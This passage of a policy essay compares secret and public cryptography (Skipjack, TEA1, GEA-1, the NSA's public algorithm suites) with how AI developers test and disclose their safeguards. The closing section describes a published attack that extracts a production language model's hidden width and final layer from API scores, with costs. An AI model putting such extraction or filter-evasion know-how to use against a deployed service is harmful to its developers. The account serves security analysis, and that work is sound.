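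To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know who the examiners were, what access they had and for how long, and whether the developer fixed what they found. A company can publish all of this without revealing how its filters work. Casper and colleagues similarly called in 2024 for auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help if they interpret "non-sensitive" broadly. It would be better if the examiners published a summary themselves, after giving the developer time to fix the flaws and object to specific details.

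Publication alone won't make a company fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to correct deficiencies, and that reviews could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". OpenAI repaired its agent within a day, which shows that a developer may act without such a duty. But that fix presumably took little effort, and a finding that required a three-month delay would be a harder test of a voluntary arrangement.

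Government examiners have their own interests. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, at about the same time, signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services (Meyer, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025). The British government became a partner of a company whose safeguards its own institute was testing. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when its mission widened to emphasise American leadership in AI standards, national security and innovation (BABL AI, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024, updated later). An agency with that mission might hesitate to embarrass an American company. A government might also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that its rivals use, much as the NSA had reasons to keep good ciphers from other countries.

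The best protection against this is to have several examiners who don't answer to the same people. The American and British institutes are only partly independent, since their governments are close allies and they have worked on some of the same systems together. Private evaluators and universities would add variety. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen CAISI so it can do this. CAISI has access to national security expertise that no state or university can fully match, but if it were the only examiner, nobody else could report what it chose to withhold.

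## What was found when secret ciphers were opened

Outsiders can rarely tell how good a confidential review was, but the 1993 review of Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher, is an exception. Five cryptographers approved the cipher that July, and the NSA published it five years later, so anyone could check their work.

Skipjack is also the best available evidence about the kind of cipher the STU-III used. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) describes it as representative of a family of Type 1 ciphers that the NSA developed in 1980 for all levels of classified data. The STU-III went into production in 1987 with a Type 1 cipher that the NSA has never publicly named. That cipher may have come from a different family, and the NSA intended Skipjack only for sensitive unclassified information. Skipjack is also not evidence about FIREFLY, which is a key exchange. But little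 other evidence is available. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) believed that Skipjack was still the only cipher of its type that the NSA had designed and released.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the government's published standard cipher. The business unit that made it also made the STU-III. Officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices. The White House announced the scheme, centred on the Clipper chip, in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack but left a way for the police to decrypt them.

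At the start of each call, the chip sent a "law enforcement access field" containing the call's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two agencies each held one part of this second key, and neither part was useful alone. Investigators with legal authority could get both parts, combine them and decrypt the call.

A receiving chip checked the access field before decrypting anything. The scheme depended on this check, because anyone who got around it could use the NSA's encryption while shutting out the police. Brickell and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. Somebody who knew the algorithm could build a compatible device that left out the access field, and the algorithm might reveal techniques the NSA used in ciphers for classified information. They didn't argue that secrecy made the calls safer.

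### Five experts and two meetings

The government invited the reviewers because few people outside government trusted the NSA's assurances about the cipher. Brickell came from Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning from Georgetown University, Stephen Kent from the contractor BBN, David Maher from AT&T and Walter Tuchman from the company Amperif. Maher had a conflict of interest because he was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time.

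The reviewers met for three days in June 1993 and three more in July, and worked separately in between. Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described how it had tried to break the cipher, an effort that involved dozens of people, many of them for at least a year. Kent, who already knew some of the NSA's ciphers for classified data, compared them with Skipjack. Denning, with help from NSA staff, ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer to see whether Skipjack's output looked random. She also tested the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and tracks how the differences spread.

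Even if all five had worked full-time from the first meeting to the last, they would have put in little more than 100 working days between them. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of effort and said they had therefore concentrated on the NSA's own design and evaluation process.

They reached three conclusions. One was about trying every key. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than the DES key. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after

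24 × 1.5 = 36 years

They also found no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key. In their view, the cipher satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle because its strength didn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret. They left their review of the rest of the system, including the access field and key storage, for a final report.

Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, noted that no final report had appeared and predicted that none would. He also complained that the panel could only look at the results the NSA showed it. That is a little unfair, since the reviewers saw the whole algorithm and ran their own tests. But he was right that they hadn't had time to find a subtle flaw. If the NSA's analysts had missed one, the panel probably would have too.

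### The flaw outside the cipher

The first serious fault turned up in a part of the system that the panel had put off examining. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, got some Clipper telephones. The NSA later gave him sample encryption cards, which used a chip closely related to Clipper, and let him publish whatever he found. Blaze didn't know how Skipjack worked, but he could send data to a card and see what it accepted.

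In 1994, Blaze showed that the check on the access field was too weak. A user could pass it with a field that was useless to investigators and still talk securely with an ordinary Clipper device. Keeping Skipjack secret was supposed to prevent this, but Blaze did it without learning the algorithm. He recalled that the NSA was good-natured about it. NIST (1994) responded that the technology still met its basic aim.

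The flaw weakened the government's access to calls, which many users didn't want it to have anyway, but didn't expose calls to eavesdroppers. Blaze thought Clipper would have failed even with a sound access field, because it needed special hardware when software could already encrypt cheaply, and because the stored keys would have been a very attractive target. Only AT&T ever built a full product around Clipper.

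### Skipjack in public

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published an attack on half of the cipher in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). They said they had found it after several hours of analysis.

Skipjack scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in 32 rounds, or repeated steps. Cryptographers often test such a cipher by removing rounds until they can break what remains, because the number they have to remove is a rough measure of its safety margin. The attack published on 25 June broke 16 rounds faster than trying every key, but it needed about 2⁵⁵ pairs of messages chosen by the attacker, so it was no practical danger. Biham and colleagues thought the attack might mean that the NSA hadn't left a large margin.

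The same team had stronger evidence within a week. Skipjack uses XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison, 320 times to encrypt each block. In *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), they removed three of these operations and kept all 32 rounds. A personal computer could break the resulting cipher in a few seconds.

By 1999, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005) gives the extended version. They had noticed that if two messages differ in a certain way going into a particular stretch of 24 rounds, some patterns of difference can never come out at the other end, whatever the key. An attacker can therefore rule out any key that would produce one of these patterns. Ruling out enough keys and trying the rest takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, against 2⁸⁰ for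 trying them all, so the attack is only four times faster than brute force. It also needs more than two million terabytes of memory.

The attack fails on the full 32-round cipher. With 31 rounds, each useful pair of messages eliminates about 2³² keys, but with all 32 it eliminates only about 2¹⁶, and finding those keys takes longer than trying them one at a time.

Public analysts also made mistakes. Another group, including Lars Knudsen and David Wagner, published an attack on 28 rounds of Skipjack, but Louis Granboulan found a problem with it in 2001.

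For comparison, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack, found by an AI model, on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this type today. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds in the 128-bit version, and Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, judged it no threat to the full cipher. A round of AES does much more than a round of Skipjack, so their safety margins aren't directly comparable. Still, AES's margin of three rounds out of ten after decades of public study is more comfortable than Skipjack's one out of 32 after a year.

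The thin margin could mean that the NSA knew exactly how strong the cipher needed to be, or that it was lucky. The reviewers said the design went through several versions as evaluators attacked it, and some of the details look carefully chosen. For instance, Biham and colleagues found that switching between Skipjack's two types of round every five rounds instead of every eight would have extended the impossible patterns from 24 rounds to 27. Nobody outside the agency knows whether its analysts had thought of this attack.

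Either way, the panel's conclusion held: knowing the algorithm didn't give outsiders a shortcut. This should make an outsider somewhat more confident in the STU-III's cipher. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the NSA's methods were good enough to make 98 ciphers in 100 sound, and a 25% chance that they made only 66 in 100 sound. The outsider then starts out 90% confident in the phone's cipher. Finding that Skipjack is sound raises the chance that the methods were the better ones to

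0.75 × 0.98 / 0.9 ≈ 0.82

and confidence in the STU-III's cipher to

0.82 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.66 ≈ 0.92

That gain is small but larger than the gain from 22 years without a reported break, which raised confidence only to about 90.5% by the earlier estimate. The calculation assumes that the NSA used similar methods for both ciphers. The reviewers were told that the NSA had designed and evaluated Skipjack in the same way as the ciphers that protected the country's most sensitive information.

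### DES and its unexplained parts

DES was designed partly in the open and partly in secret. The government published the algorithm in the 1970s but not the reasons for some of its features. IBM had designed it in response to a public request, the NSA had evaluated it, and the final version differed from IBM's submission. Landau recounts that an earlier IBM design had a 64-bit key, while the standard's key had 56 bits. A partly declassified NSA history says only that "they compromised on a 56-bit key", where "they" presumably means IBM and the NSA.

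Many people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness, and the tables that DES uses to replace one group of bits with another were an obvious place to look. In the early 1990s, it emerged that the designers had done the opposite. IBM and the NSA had known about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, well before anyone published it, and had built DES to resist it. Biham and colleagues mention one of the precautions: changing a single bit going into a DES table always changes at least two bits coming out, which makes differences spread faster. (Skipjack's table doesn't follow this rule.)

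The real problem with DES was its key length, which had always been public. Critics had called the key too small when the government first proposed DES, according to *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994). In July 1998, a month after the NSA released Skipjack, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The same search would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months, with a 64-bit key, and more than 100,000 years with Skipjack's 80-bit key.

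The secret part of DES was better than its critics feared, but they were right that the short, published key length was a weakness. Users who worried about it could plan around it, unlike users of two later ciphers, in which a secret part of the design shortened the key.

### TEA1's missing 48 bits

TETRA is a European standard for two-way radios used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies around the world. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept the encryption algorithms secret, showing them only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. The four algorithms, called TEA1 to TEA4, all officially had 80-bit keys.

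Three Dutch researchers, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, bought a Motorola radio, got past its protections and extracted three of the four ciphers. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), reports that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits and then uses only the compressed version. An attacker therefore has 2³² keys to try, about 4.3 billion. An ordinary graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

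The weakening was easy to see once the algorithm was available. Meijer and colleagues called it obviously deliberate, and ETSI more or less agreed. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, said in Zetter Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". He preferred not to call it a backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* took the weakening as a sign that intelligence agencies had wanted to make eavesdropping easy. The two explanations overlap, because governments restricted exports of strong ciphers largely so that they could keep eavesdropping.

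Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, since a public attack broke DES, whose key is 24 bits longer, in 1998. According to Crypto Museum, the researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from the same year.

Manufacturers knew about the shorter key, but ETSI didn't publish it, and customers had no way to check. Foreign intelligence services could have stolen the algorithm or extracted it from a radio, as the researchers did. For more than 20 years, the secrecy probably hid the weakness from TETRA's customers more effectively than from their enemies.

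Secrecy may also have discouraged people from looking at the parts that were public. One of the most serious flaws Meijer and colleagues found was visible in the published standard, and it affects radios whichever cipher they use. The secret algorithm that hides radios' identities on the network also had a flaw, so Murgatroyd wasn't quite right to say in ETSI's defence that every flaw except TEA1's was in the protocol, not the algorithms.

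At the time of the interview, ETSI had written three replacement ciphers and intended to keep those secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments. It later changed its mind, but *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that ETSI decided to publish the algorithms only after the Dutch researchers had extracted them.

### GEA-1

ETSI had also kept two mobile phone ciphers secret. In 1998, six organisations spent 429 working days on one of them, GEA-1, which had a 64-bit key and encrypted data on early mobile internet connections. The requirements were for it to be generally exportable and as strong as possible within that limit, but they gave no figure.

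Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the GEA-1 algorithm from an anonymous source and found that its real strength was 40 bits (*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, 2021). GEA-1 keeps its working data in three registers. Two of them hold 64 bits in total, so together they should have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. The way the cipher fills them allows only 2⁴⁰, and an attacker can search those separately from the third register.

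This weakness was much better hidden than TEA1's. To test whether it could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues changed the wiring of the two registers at random a million times, and never produced a cipher nearly as weak as the real one. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds of such an accident to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row. The 40-bit figure also matches a French rule of 1998, which relaxed controls on using and importing ciphers that could be broken in 2⁴⁰ attempts.

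ETSI had GEA-1 evaluated before it went into phones. The evaluators concluded that it would be exportable and that it gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping" in its setting. Experts with full access to the designs had approved both Skipjack and GEA-1, and a customer couldn't have told from the verdicts which cipher was weak.

Two researchers broke GEA-1 on stage in 2011 but never published the details. ETSI banned it from new phones in 2013, but in 2021 the Bochum team found it in current Android phones and iPhones. By then it posed little threat to users, because most data travelled over newer networks with further encryption on top.

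### The ciphers nobody writes about

These cases make secret ciphers look bad, and Meijer and colleagues list several more that failed once outsiders saw them. But researchers don't choose which ciphers to open at random, and they don't publish everything they find. A paper reporting that a secret cipher seems secure attracts little interest.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 secret ciphers are weak, and researchers open one in ten of each kind, or 20 weak ciphers and 80 sound ones. If they publish 18 of the weak ones and only 8 of the sound ones, 18 of the 26 published ciphers, or 69%, will be weak, although only 20% of all the secret ciphers are.

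The bias can also make secret ciphers look stronger than they are. A team at Bochum obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness as the Dutch researchers, but didn't intend to publish it. Owners who release a cipher voluntarily are presumably more likely to choose a good one, so Skipjack may be better than the NSA ciphers that remain secret, such as BATON.

The TETRA and GEA studies are more useful than most because each examined several ciphers from the same source and reported on all of them, good and bad.

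| Cipher | Intended users | Key length | Strength found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users worldwide | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European police and emergency services | 80 bits | No serious weakness found |
| TEA3 | Police and emergency services outside Europe | 80 bits | No serious weakness found, but one odd table |
| GEA-1 | Mobile phone users | 64 bits | 40 bits |
| GEA-2 | Mobile phone users, after export rules eased | 64 bits | About 45 bits |

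All five ciphers were secret and ETSI was responsible for them all, so secrecy alone can't explain why TEA2 was so much better than TEA1.

### Skill and whose side the designer is on

Part of the difference between good and bad secret ciphers is the skill and effort that went into them. If only 24 of the NSA's evaluators each spent a year of 220 working days on Skipjack, that comes to 5,280 days, about twelve times the number budgeted for all of GEA-1. GEA-2 is an example of what can happen with less effort. Beierle and colleagues found no sign that anyone had weakened it on purpose, but its security still fell well short of 64 bits. Their attack does need a lot of known data. Amzaleg and Dinur later improved the attacks on both GEA ciphers in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

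TEA3 seems to contain a plain mistake. One of its tables should have 256 different entries, but one value appears twice and another, which differs from it by a single bit, is missing. A cryptographer at Bochum thought this was very poorly done but couldn't see a way to exploit it. If ETSI had published the table, a student would probably have pointed out the mistake within a week.

TEA1 and GEA-1 were weak because their designers weren't trying to keep users safe, not because they lacked skill. Governments wanted both ciphers to be weak enough to export. Whoever designed GEA-1 hid its weakness well enough that outsiders took 23 years to describe it in print. Some European police forces, by contrast, paid for TEA2 for themselves and similar services, so they had good reason to want it strong.

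Skipjack is a less obvious case, because the government wanted to listen to some of its users. But the access field let it do that without weakening the cipher, and a weak cipher would have let other countries listen too. With DES, the NSA seems to have wanted both to stop others from listening and to be able to listen itself. It helped make the cipher resistant to an attack that few people knew about, and accepted a key so short that a very rich organisation could try every possible one.

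The NSA put its best people to work on ciphers of this kind, and it wanted the STU-III's users to be safe. These are better reasons to trust the phone than the absence of a reported break, but they don't apply to a cipher that the NSA might have designed for somebody else.

Customers can't always tell whether a cipher's designer is working in their interest. ETSI designed TEA1 and TEA2 for different buyers but gave them nearly identical names. Murgatroyd thought that having several ciphers should have warned people that some were weaker. But a power company outside Europe was probably offered only TEA1 and may never have heard of the others.

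An outside examiner would have noticed TEA1's short key almost immediately, but customers would have benefited only if the examiner had been free to publish the finding, as the Skipjack reviewers were. Murgatroyd told his interviewer he saw nothing wrong with a similar arrangement for TETRA, provided the examiners didn't release the algorithms. When she asked why ETSI couldn't at least have told people the true key length, he answered "why not indeed?" and then said the algorithms were private.

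## Why the NSA adopted public algorithms

TETRA's customers had to trust designers who weren't always working for them. The NSA has much less of a conflict of interest when it chooses algorithms to protect the US government's secrets, so its choices are useful evidence of what it considers strong. For decades it chose classified ciphers, but since 2003 the government has also let its agencies protect classified data with a cipher whose design is public.

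### From AES to Suite B

The cipher was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 to replace DES. NIST had picked it from 15 candidates after a public contest in which cryptographers, including rival designers, tried to break the entries. Two Belgians had designed AES, so the NSA was approving a foreign cipher that its adversaries had been free to study from the start.

A secure call or message needs more than a cipher. In February 2005, the NSA announced Suite B, a full set of public algorithms for classified and unclassified data. Nextgov's *NSA posts notice about faster, lighter crypto* (2005) reports that the wider modernisation programme behind it had gone on for years "with little fanfare".

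Suite B used AES for encryption and a variant of Diffie and Hellman's method for key exchange. The variant replaces ordinary remainders with points on an elliptic curve, which lets it use much shorter numbers. A related method produced digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The last component was a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. According to the NSA's Suite B web page, 128-bit AES keys and a 256-bit curve were adequate for information classified up to Secret, while Top Secret required 256-bit keys and a 384-bit curve. The agency also licensed 26 patents from Certicom, a Canadian company, so it could pass the rights on to manufacturers.

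### The current list and its deadlines

In 2015, the NSA replaced Suite B with the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite, because a large quantum computer could work out the private numbers in the key exchanges then in use. No such machine existed, but the NSA pointed out that its systems last for decades and some of their data must stay secret for years longer. It kept only the larger key sizes and let manufacturers use older methods, such as RSA, while it waited for replacements, which it included in CNSA 2.0, announced in 2022.

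| Purpose | Suite B for Top Secret (2005) | CNSA 1.0 (2015) | CNSA 2.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES-256 | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| Key exchange | 384-bit elliptic curve | The same, or Diffie–Hellman or RSA with at least 3,072 bits | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signatures | 384-bit elliptic curve | The same, or RSA with at least 3,072 bits | ML-DSA-87; LMS or XMSS for software |
| Hash | SHA-384 | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

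The deadlines apply to national security systems, which include classified networks, weapons and most systems that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies run. From 1 January 2027, new commercial equipment for these systems must support the quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA wants older equipment that can't support them removed by 2030. Morgan Stern of the NSA says all these systems should be quantum-resistant by 2031 (Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*).

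A link between two devices is safe only if both have switched. If a share p of devices has switched and any two are equally likely to talk, p² of the links are safe. When half the devices have switched, a quarter of the links are safe, and when 99% have, 98% are. A partial switch protects proof of identity less, because an attacker who can forge one old credential may be able to get into the whole network.

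On 2 December 2026, the NSA told owners and suppliers to speed up. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

### Two layers of ordinary products

A product can be insecure even if its encryption algorithm is sound. A programmer might implement AES perfectly and then leave the key where a thief can read it. The NSA therefore requires official validation of commercial products for these systems. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect classified data with such products, provided they use two independent layers of encryption. One product encrypts the message, and a second, typically from another manufacturer, encrypts the result.

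Suppose that each product has a 5% chance of containing a serious bug, and that the algorithm they share has a 0.1% chance of being weak. With one layer, the chance of exposure is about 5.1%. With two, it is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05² ≈ 0.35%

The second layer removes nearly all the risk from bugs but none of the risk from a flawed algorithm. Both layers draw on the same list of algorithms, so the NSA seems to have worried more about careless manufacturers than about faulty mathematics. Using a different kind of mathematics in each layer would help protect against a flawed algorithm as well.

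### The reasons on record

On its page, the NSA gives secure information sharing as its motive for using public standards. Its examples are passing intelligence to state and local emergency services and helping soldiers exchange urgent information with "non-traditional coalition partners". NIST's official definition, *Suite B*, also mentions allies. Giving a classified cipher to a temporary ally would have meant the kind of teaching Boak warned against.

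According to the page, public algorithms would also bring a broader range of products to more customers. A manufacturer could sell the same device to the Army and to a bank, and the NSA didn't intend to apply arms-export rules to it, although the Commerce Department still had to license exports. Cost was presumably also a motive, though the page doesn't mention it. The agency has promoted the layered programme partly as a way to field equipment in months instead of years.

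These advantages don't make public algorithms harder to break, since allies can share a weak cipher just as easily, and it may be cheaper. They are reasons to prefer public algorithms once somebody has established that the algorithms are strong enough.

Availability affects security indirectly, because people can't use equipment they don't have. Suppose that officials encrypt 30% of their sensitive calls with a secret cipher that never fails, but would encrypt 90% with a public cipher that has a 5% chance of being weak. On average, the public cipher protects 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the calls. But if it is weak, all the calls encrypted with it are exposed together, including those of everyone else who uses it. An agency with a few secrets that must not leak might reasonably want to protect them differently.

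There is an official argument based on testing, but it comes from the White House and concerns the newer algorithms. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies that many of the world's most respected cryptographers evaluated the candidates during a ten-year NIST process. That is a reason to trust the algorithms, though the memo's purpose was to get agencies to adopt them. The NSA's own analysts have presumably studied them too, and outsiders can't tell which review mattered more to the agency.

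### Suite A

The NSA kept some secret algorithms in another set, Suite A, for uses where Suite B "may not be appropriate". It has described these uses as some categories of especially sensitive information that make up a small part of the market. That small part could still include the most important secrets, but the agency's page gives no examples. According to the page, Suite A contains both classified and unclassified algorithms, and either suite can protect information that comes from sensitive intelligence sources.

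The names of the algorithms are unclassified, according to NSA's *Cryptographic Modernization (CryptoMod) Classification Guide* (2010). They include BATON and FIREFLY, which the STU-III's replacement used, and SAVILLE from the STU-II. According to a 2019 specification for a device that loads keys into other equipment, ACCORDION encrypts keys, MEDLEY encrypts stored data, SILVER LINING produces signatures, and SPONDULIX-S lets two devices agree on a key. Little more than the names of JOSEKI and WEASEL is public.

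### Strong enough for Top Secret

The NSA would have a great deal to lose if AES-256 were weak. Its approval is therefore better evidence of security than ETSI's assurances about TEA1, a cipher that protected other people's conversations. The agency evidently judged that publishing these algorithms didn't make them too weak for Top Secret data. That doesn't mean it considers them stronger than its classified ones, or that secrecy would add nothing. Suite A suggests that the NSA still thinks secrecy is worth the trouble where few people need the equipment and it doesn't have to be shared with allies.

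The agency also hasn't extended its acceptance of public algorithms to everything people discover about them. Two cases in late 2026 went quite differently. On 16 November, Anthropic privately shared a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and published it two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack was far slower against the real standards than methods already known. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel expected improvements and advised users to choose the highest security level they could, which CNSA 2.0 already requires.

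The other case is still mostly secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cyber agencies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

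Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use that word for flaws that may fall well short of a practical attack. The report is unconfirmed. If it is true, the public missed a flaw for two decades in an algorithm that the NSA had approved for Secret data. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the undisclosed weaknesses. The NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms in 2015, but this is weak evidence that it knew, because it dropped 128-bit AES at the same time and nobody reports that AES is broken.

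The NSA is considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. A short delay while owners replace a weak algorithm is easy to defend, but a permanent first look is harder to justify because the NSA also breaks other countries' codes. It would also weaken the public testing that the approved algorithms depend on.

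### What a similar change would require of AI safeguards

The NSA's main recorded reason for adopting public algorithms was that two armies can't talk securely unless their equipment uses the same algorithms. This reason hardly applies to AI filters, because two AI companies can run completely different filters without inconvenience. A developer would have to gain something else from a public filter, such as better protection or the savings from not building its own.

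Above all, developers would need a public testing process that had earned people's trust. In cryptography, designers submit complete descriptions of their algorithms, rivals attack them for years, and weak candidates drop out before anyone relies on them. For example, in July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers, using an AI model, had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method. HAWK was fairly far along in the selection process, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that no standards body had adopted it, so users had nothing to replace. NIST has also picked HQC, which rests on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026).

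No frontier developer appears to have put its full set of safeguards through anything comparable. A similar contest for filters would need complete designs from several developers, testers with no stake in the result, and a record of failed attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies for such a record, covering what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. A filter that nobody has broken after 5,000 hours of skilled work deserves more confidence than one that nobody has attacked, but a list of successful jailbreaks wouldn't show the difference.

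The testers would also need a measure of strength that stays consistent across tests. Cryptographers can estimate how many operations the best known attack takes and choose a key long enough to make that attack impractical. The score of Anthropic's nuclear filter depended on who wrote the test prompts, and the company has no equivalent of a longer key to stop the prompts that got through. A developer isn't ready to publish a filter's design if doing so would let attackers through within days, even if the contest to test it is a good one.

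When something goes wrong, AI developers can fix it faster than the NSA can. The NSA has allowed nine years, from 2022 to 2031, to move its systems to CNSA 2.0, partly because some old equipment can't run the new algorithms. OpenAI fixed the holes that CAISI found in its agent within one business day. A company that runs its model on its own servers can therefore risk publishing a less certain design than the NSA could, provided it can repair the faults people find. Like the NSA, it could also keep a small set of things secret, such as the list of signs that someone is building a nuclear weapon.

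The speed of change makes testing harder, though. AES had been through a little over two years of public attack when NIST selected it in October 2000, and it is still on the NSA's list. If a filter entered a contest of that length today, the developer would probably retire the model it protects before the contest ended.

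## How much attackers need to know about an AI system

Boak thought that attackers take longer to break a system when they don't know how it works. Developers who hide their filter designs rely on the same idea, but an AI model's customers can query it as often as they can afford. The model's answers reveal some of what the developer withholds, and attackers may not need some of the rest.

### What the answers give away

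A language model chooses each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer then turns those numbers into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and words with higher scores are more likely to come next. If g is the hidden vector, the scores are

z = Wg

where W is a table with one row for each word and h columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 words, but h, the width of the hidden layer, is usually a few thousand. Developers often keep the width secret because it is a clue to the size of the whole model.

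Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the width from the scores. Imagine a model with four words, a width of 2, and rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) in W. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden vector | Scores for the four words |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. But the third list is the first plus twice the second, and every later list can also be built from the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The number of independent lists, meaning lists that can't be built from the others, is called the rank of the matrix of scores. Here it is 2, the same as the width. A model with a width of 2,048 will produce 2,048 independent lists and no more, however many prompts the outsider tries.

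Computers round numbers, so in practice the researchers looked for a sharp drop from real variation to rounding errors. They tested the method on six open models, and for five their estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services didn't hand out complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service gave information about the five most likely words and let customers push chosen words up or down, and the researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

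| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The services for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same flaw. Both companies then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another group had discovered the flaw at about the same time, so it probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long even if the researchers had kept quiet.

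Less than a year after OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's architecture, these tests showed that outsiders could cheaply learn something about the company's other models. They didn't learn much, though. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they got. It certainly wouldn't help anyone make a poison. The leak also came from features that customers found useful, so closing it would make the service less useful to them. One suggested defence mostly avoids this problem by padding the last layer with dummy dimensions, so that the model looks wider than it is.

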